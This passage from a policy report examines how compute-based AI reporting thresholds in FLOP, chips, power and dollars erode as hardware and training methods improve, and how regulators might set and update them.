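How much this wider access matters depends on the kind of danger. Large developers can use their newest models to find and fix software flaws before people with weaker models exploit them, so a given hacking ability may become less dangerous as the frontier advances. Biology may be different, because even a much better model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with an older one. A model that could design such an agent would remain dangerous however far it fell behind the frontier, and training a model with that ability would take fewer chips each year.

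## When a training run would fall below a reporting line

Faster chips can take a training run below a cluster threshold that counts chips, megawatts or dollars. They can't do this alone if the threshold is in FLOP/s and states a number format, because a run of a given size then needs the same total speed on any chip. The American threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high enough to miss a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP from the start, because such a run needs less than a third of that speed.

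Better methods matter only when the concern is a capability. They reduce the compute needed to reach that capability, so every kind of threshold, including one set in FLOP, becomes less effective over time.

### The speed a run needs

The hardware formula from the start of the report can be rearranged to give the combined peak speed of the cluster:

peak speed needed = training compute ÷ (utilisation × duration)

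The reporting line does not depend on the number of chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP over 100 days (8.64 million seconds) at 40% utilisation needs a cluster with a 16-bit peak of 10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 8.64×10^6), or 2.9×10^19 FLOP/s. Either 29,000 H100s or 7,200 Rubin chips would provide that.

The table shows the peak speed needed for 10^26 FLOP under other assumptions, in units of 10^19 FLOP/s. The American threshold is 10 in these units.

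| Duration | 20% utilisation | 40% utilisation | 60% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 19 | 9.6 | 6.4 |
| 60 days | 9.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 days | 5.8 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| 180 days | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 8.6 months | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

Only a 30-day run at 20% utilisation would need a cluster above the threshold. At 40% utilisation, a cluster exactly at the threshold would finish the run in 29 days. Leading models usually train for two to four months, which would allow a smaller cluster.

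Longer runs and higher utilisation reduce the speed needed, but only up to a point. Epoch AI's economic limit on a run is about 8.6 months, and utilisation rarely exceeds 60%. Going from 100 days at 40% utilisation to 8.6 months at 60% cuts the speed needed by a factor of about four. Chip speed has no such fixed limit in the near term. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed per chip also rose fourfold in four years, and it is still rising.

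### What the American threshold covered

At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold can perform 3.5×10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The threshold therefore matched 100-day runs about three and a half times as large as the rule's 10^26 model threshold, or runs of 10^26 FLOP completed in about 29 days.

One purpose of the rule was to identify companies with the hardware to develop powerful models. Training a model at the rule's threshold in 100 days would take 29,000 H100s, but companies only had to report clusters of about 101,000 or more. A company with 50,000 H100s and no declared plans to train such a model would have had nothing to report, although it could have trained one in about two months.

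In practice, the threshold would have worked better than this suggests, because leading companies own far more hardware than their largest training runs require, and that surplus would have put them over it. A developer with just enough chips for the run would still have had to report the run, but the government would have had no cluster report to check it against.

The threshold is more useful for the very largest runs. If past trends continue, a leading run in December 2026 would take about 3.5×10^26 FLOP, which over 100 days needs almost exactly 10^20 FLOP/s. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing speed required for the largest runs grew 3.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, leading runs would be well above the threshold by the end of 2027. There is some evidence that growth in training compute is slowing, which would delay this.

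The executive order also set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which the Commerce Department planned to cover in a separate survey, according to the Federal Register (2024). Over 100 days, a run of that size needs only 29 H100s, or about 1/3,500 of the cluster threshold, so the government would have learned almost nothing about these models from reports on large clusters.

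### Why the number format matters

A threshold in FLOP/s remains effective as hardware improves only if the counted FLOP/s rise as fast as real training speed. Speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3 provide a test, since they imply that 10^26 FLOP in 100 days takes about 35,000 H800s, 8,200 GB300s or 4,200 Rubin chips. The table adds up the peak speeds of those clusters in three ways.

| Chip | Chips needed | Combined speed, 16-bit (FLOP/s) | Combined speed, shortest format (FLOP/s) | Combined TPP |
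|---|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | 35,000 | 3.5×10^19 | 6.9×10^19 | 550 million |
| GB300 | 8,200 | 2.1×10^19 | 1.2×10^20 | 490 million |
| Rubin | 4,200 | 1.7×10^19 | 1.5×10^20 | 590 million |

The cluster needed for the run has half as much 16-bit capacity with Rubin chips as with H800s, because developers do more of the work in shorter formats, which a 16-bit count ignores. If capacity is instead measured in each chip's shortest format, it doubles from the H800 to Rubin and passes the 10^20 threshold, so the same run would be exempt on H800s but reportable on Rubin chips.

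The combined TPP (speed times bits) needed for the run varies by only about 20% across the three chips, so a threshold in TPP would have held up best over these chip generations. The threshold of 10^20 operations per second, or 1.6 billion TPP at 16 bits, is about three times what the run needs on any of the three.

### Sixteen H100-equivalents

Unlike the American threshold, the registration threshold that Scher and colleagues propose is too low for a 10^26 FLOP training run to fall below it through any plausible change in duration or utilisation. Sixteen H100s, the proposed threshold, have a combined 16-bit peak of 1.6×10^16 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, they perform about 2×10^23 FLOP in a year and would need 500 years to reach 10^26. Finishing the run in 100 days takes about 1,800 times the threshold speed.

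The proposal pairs this threshold with two limits on training compute. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and runs above 10^24 would be illegal. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which they call realistic but optimistic. At that rate, sixteen H100s reach the first limit in 7.3 days and the second in two years. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, they take 18 days and five years. An unregistered cluster could therefore complete a run that needs approval within weeks, but a banned run would take years. At the slower rate, it could also reach the American order's 10^23 threshold for biological models in about six months.

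The definition has safeguards against changes in hardware. It adds up the TPP of the chips and separately limits their memory to 1,280 GB, the amount on sixteen H100s. The memory limit matters for slow chips with a lot of memory. Nine of Huawei's Ascend 950DTs exceed it, but it takes 29 to exceed the TPP limit. For training compute, the agreement counts the higher of the operations performed and their 16-bit equivalent, so switching to 4-bit numbers does not lower a run's total.

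Unlike a chip count, a threshold like this still covers the training run as hardware improves, but it also covers smaller and smaller purchases. Two Rubin chips already have more TPP than sixteen H100s. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped TPUs worth 2 million H100-equivalents, enough for roughly 20 clusters at the American threshold or 125,000 at this one.

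### Thresholds in chips

When a threshold counts chips, faster hardware does take a fixed run below it, and the date follows from a short calculation. Suppose the run needs N chips today and chips get r times as fast each year. After t years it needs N ÷ r^t chips. Setting this equal to the threshold L and solving for t gives:

years to crossing = ln(N ÷ L) ÷ ln(r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Starting from 29,000 H100s, with r = 1.6, the rate for leading clusters, the number of chips needed falls to 10,000 after ln(2.9) ÷ ln(1.6), or 2.3 years, and to 1,000 after 7.2 years.

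The H100 came out in 2022, so the formula can be partly checked against later chips. It predicts that the run would first need fewer than 10,000 chips around the start of 2025. With 16-bit numbers, the run needed 12,900 B200s in 2024 and 11,600 GB300s in 2025. It fell below 10,000 chips only with Rubin in 2026, so the forecast was more than a year too early. The formula's rate of 1.6-fold a year is for chips installed in leading clusters between 2019 and 2025, when owners replaced V100s with A100s and then H100s. From the H100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed rose only 1.42-fold a year, close to the 1.38-fold that Pilz and colleagues give for AI chips in general. Measured speed on DeepSeek-V3 rose about 1.7-fold a year, helped by shorter formats and better software.

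A forecast from December 2026 should start from the newest chip. A run that needs 7,200 Rubin chips will need 1,000 of their successors after 4.2 years at the faster rate and 6.1 years at the slower one. If the run instead needs 4,200 chips, the measured figure, the number will fall to 1,000 after about three years at the faster rate.

No American or European threshold in force counts chips, though the draft export rule withdrawn in March 2026 did. A chip-count threshold weakens as chips improve only if each newer chip still counts as one chip. If the law converts newer chips into an equivalent number of older ones based on speed, the threshold is effectively measured in FLOP/s.

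### Thresholds in megawatts

The power a run needs also falls over time, though more slowly. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading clusters, including cooling and other overheads, improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 1.43. Nearly all of the gain came from new chips, since cooling and power conversion already wasted little.

None of the legal thresholds described earlier is set in megawatts, but power affects whether a government can find a cluster that its owner has not reported. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the level at which a way of enforcing a threshold stops working the "enforcement breaking point". For satellite surveillance they put it at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites reliably detect data centres above that level, largely by their cooling equipment,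 but may miss smaller ones.

By that ratio, the 29,000 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run need 29 megawatts, or 44 at the ratio of chips to power in xAI's Colossus cluster. The 7,200 Rubin chips need about 18 megawatts, by Nvidia's estimate of 40,000 chips per 100 megawatts. At an improvement of 1.34-fold a year, the power needed falls from 18 to 10 megawatts in two years. At the speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3, 4,200 Rubin chips need about 10.5 megawatts, so the run is already close to the reporting line.

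As chips become more efficient, 10 megawatts also supports more computing power. It can run about 4,000 Rubin chips, which together have the 16-bit speed of 16,000 H100s. A satellite may therefore miss more computing power each year even if it detects buildings just as well. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding clusters of fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

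### Thresholds in dollars

Scharre projected in 2024 that the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run would fall from $155 million that year to $30 million in 2029, in 2022 dollars. The projection assumes hardware price-performance doubles every 2.1 years. Scharre concluded that relatively few developers could afford such a run during the 2020s.

By the same formula, the run should cost about $60 million in December 2026. On rented chips it costs three to five times as much, from $192 million at EconoTimes' October price for H100s to $275 million at Ornn's December price for B200s. For a company that owns its chips, the cost is the value the chips lose during the run, which is only $44 million to $65 million. Scharre's projection was therefore about right for owners but far too low for renters, who paid market prices during a shortage.

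The crossing formula works for dollars too, with price-performance growth in place of chip speed. The cost of a $192 million training run falls to the $100 million minimum in California's vetoed bill SB 1047 in 2.5 years if computing power per dollar grows by 30% a year, and in 1.6 years at the 49% that Epoch AI found for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. It would fall to Scharre's $30 million in mid-2031 at the faster rate or early 2034 at the slower one.

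Recent prices give reason to distrust such dates. In October 2025 the run cost $119 million on one-year H100 contracts. At 30% a year, the cost should have dropped below $100 million in the middle of 2026, but rents rose and the cost increased instead. Ornn's H100 price went from $2.69 to $3.28 an hour in the month to September 7 (정, 2026, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*), which added about $41 million to the cost of the run.

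Prices have also diverged between old and new chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* reports that the median advertised price of the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for the group that includes the H100 and A100 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. The listings change from month to month, so these medians don't measure price changes cleanly, but they do show that what a dollar threshold covers depends on which chips the law uses to calculate the cost. SB 1047 specified average cloud prices, which leaves the choice of chips partly open.

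### When the concern is a capability

If regulators care about what a model can do, better methods have to go into the formula as well. Suppose they reduce the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of a each year. The yearly improvement is then:

- a, for thresholds in FLOP or FLOP/s;
- a × r, for thresholds in chips;
- a times the yearly gain in energy efficiency or price-performance, for thresholds in megawatts or dollars.

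The working figure for a is 3, though estimates range from about 1.6 to 10 or more. Chips also get 1.6 times as fast each year, so the number needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 4.8 a year. A capability that takes 29,000 H100s would then need 10,000 chips after eight months and 1,000 after about two years. One that takes 7,200 Rubin chips would need 1,000 after 15 months.

Better training methods also weaken thresholds set in FLOP, which hardware progress doesn't affect. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25, the EU threshold, after 2.1 years and 10^24 after 4.2. In a similar calculation, Scharre assumed that methods improve about 2.7-fold a year and projected that a 10^24 FLOP model in 2028 would match a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024.

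Even a threshold of sixteen H100-equivalents would eventually be too high if training methods kept improving. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size can perform 5.5×10^22 FLOP in 100 days. If methods improved threefold a year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would need only that much compute in just under seven years. It would take 16 years at 1.6-fold a year and a little over three at tenfold. The cluster threshold proposed by Scher and colleagues therefore depends on restricting research into better methods as well as training, and they want to restrict both.

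The cost of matching an older model's performance falls fastest. Scharre projected that matching a 10^26 FLOP model from 2024 would cost around $10 million by 2026 and less than $1 million by 2028. If the compute needed fell by a factor of three each year, it would fall about 24-fold between early 2024 and December 2026, to 4×10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $8 million at October's H100 rents. Scharre's formula gives $3.4 million for the same date. High rents have therefore set this decline back by less than a year, but they have reversed the decline in the cost of a run of fixed size.

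Regulators have more time when a model's training compute is far above the threshold. A 10^26 FLOP run could match the capabilities of a 3.5×10^26 FLOP model after a little over a year. For a 10^28 FLOP model, which Scharre expected by the late 2020s, this would take four to five years.

### What would change the dates

If a changed assumption multiplies the number of chips needed by k, the crossing comes ln(k) ÷ ln(r) years later, or earlier if k is less than one. The table applies this formula to the 4.2 years it takes for the number of chips needed for a 10^26 FLOP run to fall from 7,200 Rubin chips to 1,000 of their successors.

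| Change in assumption | Effect on chips needed today | New time to crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% utilisation instead of 40% | Doubles to 14,400 | 5.7 years |
| 180 days instead of 100 | Falls to 4,000 | 2.9 years |
| Speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3 | Falls to 4,200 | 3.1 years |
| Full 4-bit peak speed at 40% utilisation | Falls to 830 | Already crossed |
| Chip speed grows 1.38-fold a year | None | 6.1 years |

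The 4-bit case shows how much a threshold set in chips could weaken if software caught up with the hardware. It is also the least realistic row, because measured training speeds are about a fifth of the assumed speed. If a developer uses 22% more compute to make up for the slight loss of quality in 4-bit training, the run would fall below the reporting line about five months later.

The formula assumes that chips keep improving at a steady rate. Scharre cites a 2022 analysis in which Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expected GPU performance to stop improving between 2027 and 2035, as transistors approach the size of a single silicon atom. A 2023 study by Ho and colleagues expected microprocessors to reach fundamental limits on energy efficiency later, in the mid-2040s. In Scharre's own example, progress slows from 2027 and stops by 2035, which gives the same final result as a sudden stop in about 2031.

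If chips stopped getting faster, the run might never fall below the reporting line. If chip speed grew 1.6-fold a year and then stopped growing during 2031, the number of chips the run needs would level off between 700 and 1,100, depending on when in the year progress ended. A difference of a few months could therefore determine whether the run ever fell below a 1,000-chip threshold. If progress stopped at the end of 2027, the run would need about 4,500 chips indefinitely.

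However, a limit on transistors is not quite a limit on chips. A rule that counts packages would keep getting weaker if manufacturers joined more pieces of silicon in each package, as Nvidia did with Blackwell. The power needed would not fall much in that case, because more silicon uses more electricity. Scharre also mentions better packaging and more specialised chips as ways around the limit.

Price-performance could also stall even as chips get faster. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the cost of AI chip components, up from 52% in early 2024. If memory prices keep rising, a given training run could stay above a reporting threshold set in dollars for years, while faster chips continue to bring runs below thresholds set in number of chips.

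Training methods could keep improving after hardware progress reached any of these plateaus. At the threefold rate, the number of chips needed for a fixed capability would still fall by two-thirds each year. That rate would drop if slower growth in compute also slowed the research.

### Crossing dates by type of threshold

Each entry in the table gives the years until the run falls below the threshold, with a range in brackets. The starting point is a 100-day run in December 2026 at 40% utilisation, using Rubin chips where the type of chip matters. The table assumes that methods improve threefold a year, with a range of 1.6 to 10. The ranges for chips and power also cover slower hardware progress and the speeds measured on DeepSeek-V3. The dollar figures cover rental costs from $192 million to $275 million and price-performance growth of 30% to 49%.

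| Threshold | What erodes it | Run of 10^26 FLOP | Capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | Better methods | Never | Immediately |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Better methods | Never | 2.1 (1.0–4.9) |
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | Better methods | Never | 4.2 (2.0–9.8) |
| 10^20 FLOP/s, 16-bit (2024 US proposal) | Better methods, longer runs | Already below | Already below |
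| 12 million TPP (US export rule) | Better methods, longer runs | Never | 3.3 (1.6–7.8) |
| 16 H100-equivalents (Scher and colleagues) | Better methods, longer runs | Never | 6.8 (3.3–16) |
| 10,000 chips (illustrative) | Faster chips, better methods | Already below | Already below |
| 1,000 chips (illustrative) | Faster chips, better methods | 4.2 (3.1–6.1) | 1.3 (0.5–2.5) |
| 10 megawatts (satellite detection) | More efficient chips, better methods | 2.0 (0.2–2.6) | Less than 1 |
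| $100 million (California's vetoed SB 1047) | Cheaper computing, better methods | 1.6–3.9, or never if rents stay high | 0.2–1.4 |

"Never" means that no plausible improvement in hardware, utilisation or duration would take the run below the threshold. For the export rule, it also assumes that the whole run takes place in one data centre or a group of linked ones. That rule applies only to computing for companies from China and the other listed countries. The entry for 10^26 FLOP is immediate because a capability that takes exactly that much compute today is already at the threshold, so any improvement in methods takes it below.

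## Setting and updating the reporting line

A cluster threshold of 450 million TPP (processing speed times bit length) would cover the hardware for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP on H800s, GB300s or Rubin chips, judging by their speeds on DeepSeek-V3. That is equivalent to about 28,400 H100s or 3,200 Rubin chips. It is a little over a quarter of the threshold the United States proposed in 2024, if that threshold refers to 16-bit numbers. A developer willing to train for 8.6 months, Epoch AI's economic limit, could use a smaller cluster, so the threshold would have to be about 180 million TPP to cover that case.

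Even with a better unit, regulators must decide which chips belong to the same cluster and when to change the threshold. Experts disagree about whether the threshold should go up or down.

### Which property of the chips to count

The simplest way to fix the American definition would be to specify 16-bit numbers. Owners could then add up one figure from each data sheet. But as developers shift to shorter formats, this threshold would miss more training runs.

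TPP handles that shift better, but it converts between number formats at a fixed rate. If 4-bit training ever reached 40% of Rubin's peak speed, 830 chips could do the run. Together they would have only 116 million TPP, so a threshold of 450 million would not cover them.

A more cautious method is to count each chip's speed in its shortest format. Erben and colleagues recommend this for measuring training compute when tasks in different formats share a chip, and accept that it may overstate the total. For clusters, this method would count a Rubin chip at about five times its measured training speed.

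Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that the American order counted both integer and floating-point operations, while the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations, so a model trained with integers might escape it. Current hardware makes training with integers unattractive, since Rubin is 70 times slower with 8-bit integers than with 8-bit floating-point numbers.

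Adding a memory criterion would help cover clusters of slow chips that have a lot of memory. At the H100's ratio of memory to speed, 450 million TPP corresponds to about 2.3 million GB. A cluster of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips would reach that much memory at 15,800 chips, but the TPP threshold only at 51,400. The smaller cluster would need about 11 months for a run of 10^26 FLOP, so the memory criterion would mainly add slow clusters. It would also cover hardware that companies bought to run finished models, because running them takes a lot of memory.

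A cluster should be reportable if it exceeds either limit. Requiring it to exceed both would exempt many clusters of new chips, because memory has grown more slowly than speed. A cluster of 7,800 Rubin chips, for example, would have more than twice the threshold TPP but still be below the memory limit.

### Which chips belong together

Lowering the 300 Gbit/s figure in the 2024 proposal's network clause would bring in more sites, but lowering it too far would also bring in unrelated machines. If the clause were dropped, the rule would need another boundary, such as a building, an owner or a shared training job.

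Counting all the chips under one owner is the most practical replacement. It would cover a company that spreads 30,000 H100s over ten sites, whatever the speed of the links between them. Companies that use their chips only to serve customers would also have to report them, even with no plans to train on them. That burden is modest if the report is short, and the information is useful because the same chips could later train a model.

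A reporting rule based on chip ownership would also have gaps. A developer that rents 10,000 chips from each of three cloud companies owns none of them, so the rule would also need to count rented chips or rely on cloud companies to identify large customers. A corporate group could stay below the reporting line by dividing its chips among subsidiaries, unless the rule added them together. Tracking individual chips would give regulators another way to check the totals.

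Volunteers who train a model over the internet each own only a few chips, but the proposal's definition of a company might still cover them as a group. According to the Federal Register, the definition includes academic institutions and any group of people "organized in some manner". But if members still own their hardware, the rule would have to count the group as possessing it. It would also have to address members abroad, to whom an American rule may not apply.

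### How many ordinary clusters a lower line would cover

Nobody publishes a census of clusters at universities, hospitals and mid-sized companies. Pilz and colleagues' data set, the best public source, leaves out most of the world's AI computing capacity, so a rough estimate has to start from the roughly 4.3 million H100s and H200s that customers bought from 2023 to 2025.

Suppose 2% to 10% of those chips, or 86,000 to 430,000, are in clusters that ordinary organisations own. If a quarter to a half of these chips are in clusters of more than 1,000 chips, and those clusters average 2,000 chips each, there are about 10 to 110 such clusters. If all clusters of more than 16 chips average between 64 and 128 chips each, there are about 700 to 6,700 of them.

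The table also gives the cost of reaching each threshold with GB300s at $40,000 apiece, excluding servers and networking. The last column uses the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours of paperwork a year, which comes to 333 hours per company if 15 companies report.

| Threshold | In H100s | Cost in GB300s | Ordinary clusters worldwide | Paperwork, hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 million TPP | 28,400 | $300 million | None or a few | Under 2,000 |
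| 15.8 million TPP | 1,000 | $11 million | 10–110 | 3,000–37,000 |
| 253,000 TPP | 16 | $200,000 | 700–6,700 | 230,000–2.2 million |

The assumed shares and cluster sizes are guesses, and the true numbers could easily lie outside these ranges. The estimate leaves out A100s, gaming cards and everything newer than the H200, so it is more likely to be too low than too high. The estimate is also global, while an American rule would reach only part of the world.

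The published evidence supports the broad pattern. El Capitan, the fastest public system in Pilz and colleagues' data, would exceed the highest of the three thresholds, but it belongs to a national laboratory. The middle threshold would cover the hardware used for several open models, including the 1,024 H100s for Olmo 3.1 32B and the 792 GB200s for Marin's latest model.

The middle threshold already equals only 113 Rubin chips, fewer than fill two racks. A hospital that replaced an old cluster with a new one at the same price could cross the threshold without changing its work. For small owners, a one-page registration would make more sense than the quarterly reports and follow-up questions the Commerce Department planned.

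### Moving the line

A legislature could write a falling threshold into the law to account for better methods. At the working rate of threefold a year, 450 million TPP would become 17 million after three years, close to the middle threshold in the table. But estimates of the rate vary so much that the schedule could set the threshold far too high or too low. At 1.6-fold a year, the threshold should be 110 million TPP after three years, and at tenfold it should be 450,000, or 28 H100s.

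A threshold can also be set to move automatically with the leading models or clusters. Heim and Koessler give the example of a model threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model. The equivalent for clusters would be a tenth of the leading cluster's speed. If past trends have continued, that is about 10^20 FLOP/s today, the same as the American proposal, and it would rise 2.5-fold a year. This keeps the number of reporting companies small, but after three years a cluster could be 15 times as fast as today's threshold and still go unreported.

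Such a rule also depends on figures that leading companies no longer publish. Writing about the EU's model threshold, Erben and colleagues warn that a company could choose what to disclose to influence the threshold, and that developers would find it hard to plan.

One option is to review the threshold at fixed dates, perhaps once or twice a year. This gives time for consultation, but developers can time their projects around the reviews, and a sudden advance may come just after one. The threshold must also allow for growth between reviews. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a regulator that reviews every six months has to allow for a doubling.

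The other option is continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which Erben and colleagues tentatively prefer. Such a body can respond sooner and builds up expertise, but it costs more and exposes developers to unexpected changes. Erben and colleagues suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds, since a training run takes two to six months and developers need to know the rules before starting. Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether the threshold needs updating.

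A yearly review of the cluster threshold, with the power to act sooner, seems a reasonable compromise because companies plan large clusters well in advance and Nvidia releases new chips roughly once a year.

### Raising or lowering it

Those who want to raise thresholds worry mainly about how many developers the thresholds cover. Erben and colleagues think a compute threshold works best when it identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their projections of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 range from 25 to 2,007, and the EU's regulators could not examine them all at the upper end. They therefore suggest raising the threshold as training compute grows. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would also cover many old models.

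France and Germany made a similar case for their own companies, pushing for a higher EU threshold to reduce the burden on them, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. In the United States, Omaar objected in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* that the 2024 proposal could burden open-source projects and miss models that perform well with less compute.

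The case for lowering thresholds, or at least keeping them where they are, is that better methods make a model just below a fixed threshold more capable each year. Lowering the threshold as fast as methods improve would keep that capability constant.

Heim and Koessler regard that rate as an upper limit. Society may get better at defending itself, which would make a given capability less dangerous and allow the threshold to fall more slowly, or even rise. They also accept that cheaper computing is a reason to raise a threshold, since raising it reduces the burden on smaller developers and the cost of oversight, but they add that regulators who do so accept more risk.

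The two approaches diverge quickly. If the EU had started adjusting its threshold of 10^25 FLOP when the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, raising it four- to fivefold a year would have brought it to between 2.6×10^26 and 4.3×10^26 by December 2026. That is around the estimated size of a leading run, so the threshold might now cover almost no models if growth in training compute has slowed. Dividing it by three each year would have brought it to 7.6×10^23, low enough to cover Olmo 3.1 32B.

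Much of the disagreement is about what the threshold is for. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler take this to mean the most advanced at any given time, which favours raising the threshold. A law meant to stop people from building a biological weapon would need a threshold tied to that capability. There would be no reason to raise it as the leading models improve, even though more developers would reach it each year.

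A revenue test like the one in California's SB 53 could protect small developers without raising the compute threshold. It would exempt universities, but also well-funded start-ups with dangerous models and few sales.

### Whether compute tracks risk at all

Hooker raises a more basic objection, that moving a threshold does not help if compute is a poor guide to risk. On a public leaderboard of open language models, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from 38.59% to 77.15% in about two years. Some small models also outperform far larger ones, such as Aya 23 8B, which beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. Hooker credits better data and training methods, along with techniques that use more computation after training, such as letting a model reason at length or search for information.

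Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a threshold belongs. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate compute to performance, predict a model's average error on text fairly well, but they are much less reliable for particular abilities, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models. Neither the American nor the EU policy explained its choice of number. The American order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but one such model, xTrimoPGLM, exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier ones. Developers could also avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data.

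The comparison of small and large models is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is based on parameter counts, while thresholds are set in operations. By the six-operations rule, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2×10^23 FLOP, while training one with 176 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens takes 4.2×10^23. A small model that beats a large one may therefore have had more training compute.

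Heim and Koessler mainly reply that a threshold need not measure risk precisely if it serves only as a first filter. Exceeding it should lead to notification and testing, and the safeguards a developer needs should depend on the test results. The AI Act works partly this way, since a provider can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that a threshold needs a mechanism for updating it.

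This answers the complaint that a threshold covers harmless models, but not that it misses dangerous ones, because models below the threshold never undergo the tests. Heim and Koessler expect improvements after training to help large models at least as much as small ones, so that their ranking by ability stays roughly the same. Even then, a small model could become dangerously capable while larger ones stay ahead of it. Heim and Koessler are also unsure whether compute thresholds suit specialised biological tools, which need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models.

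Hooker would replace fixed numbers with a relative measure, much as the EU defines the risk of poverty as an income below 60% of the median. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including tests for the risks they care about, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would give them a predictable workload each year if the number of new models stayed stable. An index could supplement a compute threshold, but it could not warn of a training run before it starts, because regulators cannot test a model that does not exist yet.

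The critique has less force against cluster thresholds, because a cluster's speed indicates what its owner could do, whether that is one large training run, many small ones, or running a finished model with a lot of reasoning. It is not a measure of how dangerous any particular model is. CERRE (2025), a European think tank on regulation, makes a separate objection that the AI Act's thresholds based on a single number depart from the law's technological neutrality. That objection would also apply to a cluster threshold.

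### Who can change the thresholds

The Commerce Department never finalised its rule, so it never carried out its plan to revise the cluster threshold. The duty to update the threshold regularly came from Executive Order 14110, so a later administration that revived the proposal would be wise to put review dates in the rule itself.

The EU has the strongest formal power to update its threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* (text as of July 27, 2026), the Commission "shall" amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It has not yet done so, and the threshold in that text is still 10^25. The Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) then listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. By April, the Commission still had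 not committed to a change, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the following months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026).

California's procedure has a deadline but gives the reviewing agency less power. SB 53's review clause, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour training compute over capability tests.

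Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm note, presents the review as a safeguard against "scope creep", in which more and more developers exceed a fixed threshold. But Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that the legislature must adopt any change. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general adjust the definitions directly. Lawmakers removed that power, which makes the law more predictable but slower to adapt.

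### Measurements that should prompt a review

A review is more useful if regulators decide in advance what would trigger an early one. The table suggests five measurements to watch. The review levels are judgements, and no government has adopted them.

| Measurement | Source | Latest value | Review level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed per chip | Nvidia data sheets; MLCommons tests | Rubin: 140,000 TPP, about 8.3 H800s on DeepSeek-V3 | Twice Rubin's measured speed, or 25% more speed per unit of TPP |
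| Rental price per 10^18 FLOP, 16-bit | EconoTimes (H100, October 2026); SemiAnalysis and Ornn (B200, December 2026) | $1.92 to $2.75 | $1 |
| Largest public low-communication run | Lidin and colleagues | 4.8×10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Resale of H100s and H200s | No published count; Epoch AI for original sales | Unknown; 4.3 million sold new from 2023 to 2025 | 29,000 resold in a year |
| Largest run mainly in 4-bit numbers | Nvidia's 2025 paper | 7.2×10^23 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP, or twice the speed of 8-bit training |

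If speed per unit of TPP rose, or if someone did a large training run in 4-bit, the definition's exchange rate between number formats would need to change. If hardware rents fell by about half, to $1 per 10^18 FLOP, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $100 million, and regulators should expect new developers to attempt one.

A low-communication run of 10^25 FLOP would show that the network clause no longer fits how people train large models. It would use about 21 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. The compute used in training runs over the internet has been growing 20-fold a year, so on that trend a run this large could happen about a year after Covenant-72B. Companies may also train this way between their own data centres without announcing it, so the public record gives only a minimum for the scale of such training.

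Resale is the hardest to track. The 2024 proposal would not have helped much, because it required owners to report clusters they acquired but not chips they sold. A company could have sold its old chips in small lots to buyers who each stayed below the threshold. Requiring large owners to report sales and scrapped chips would fill this gap and add little work for companies that already keep an inventory.
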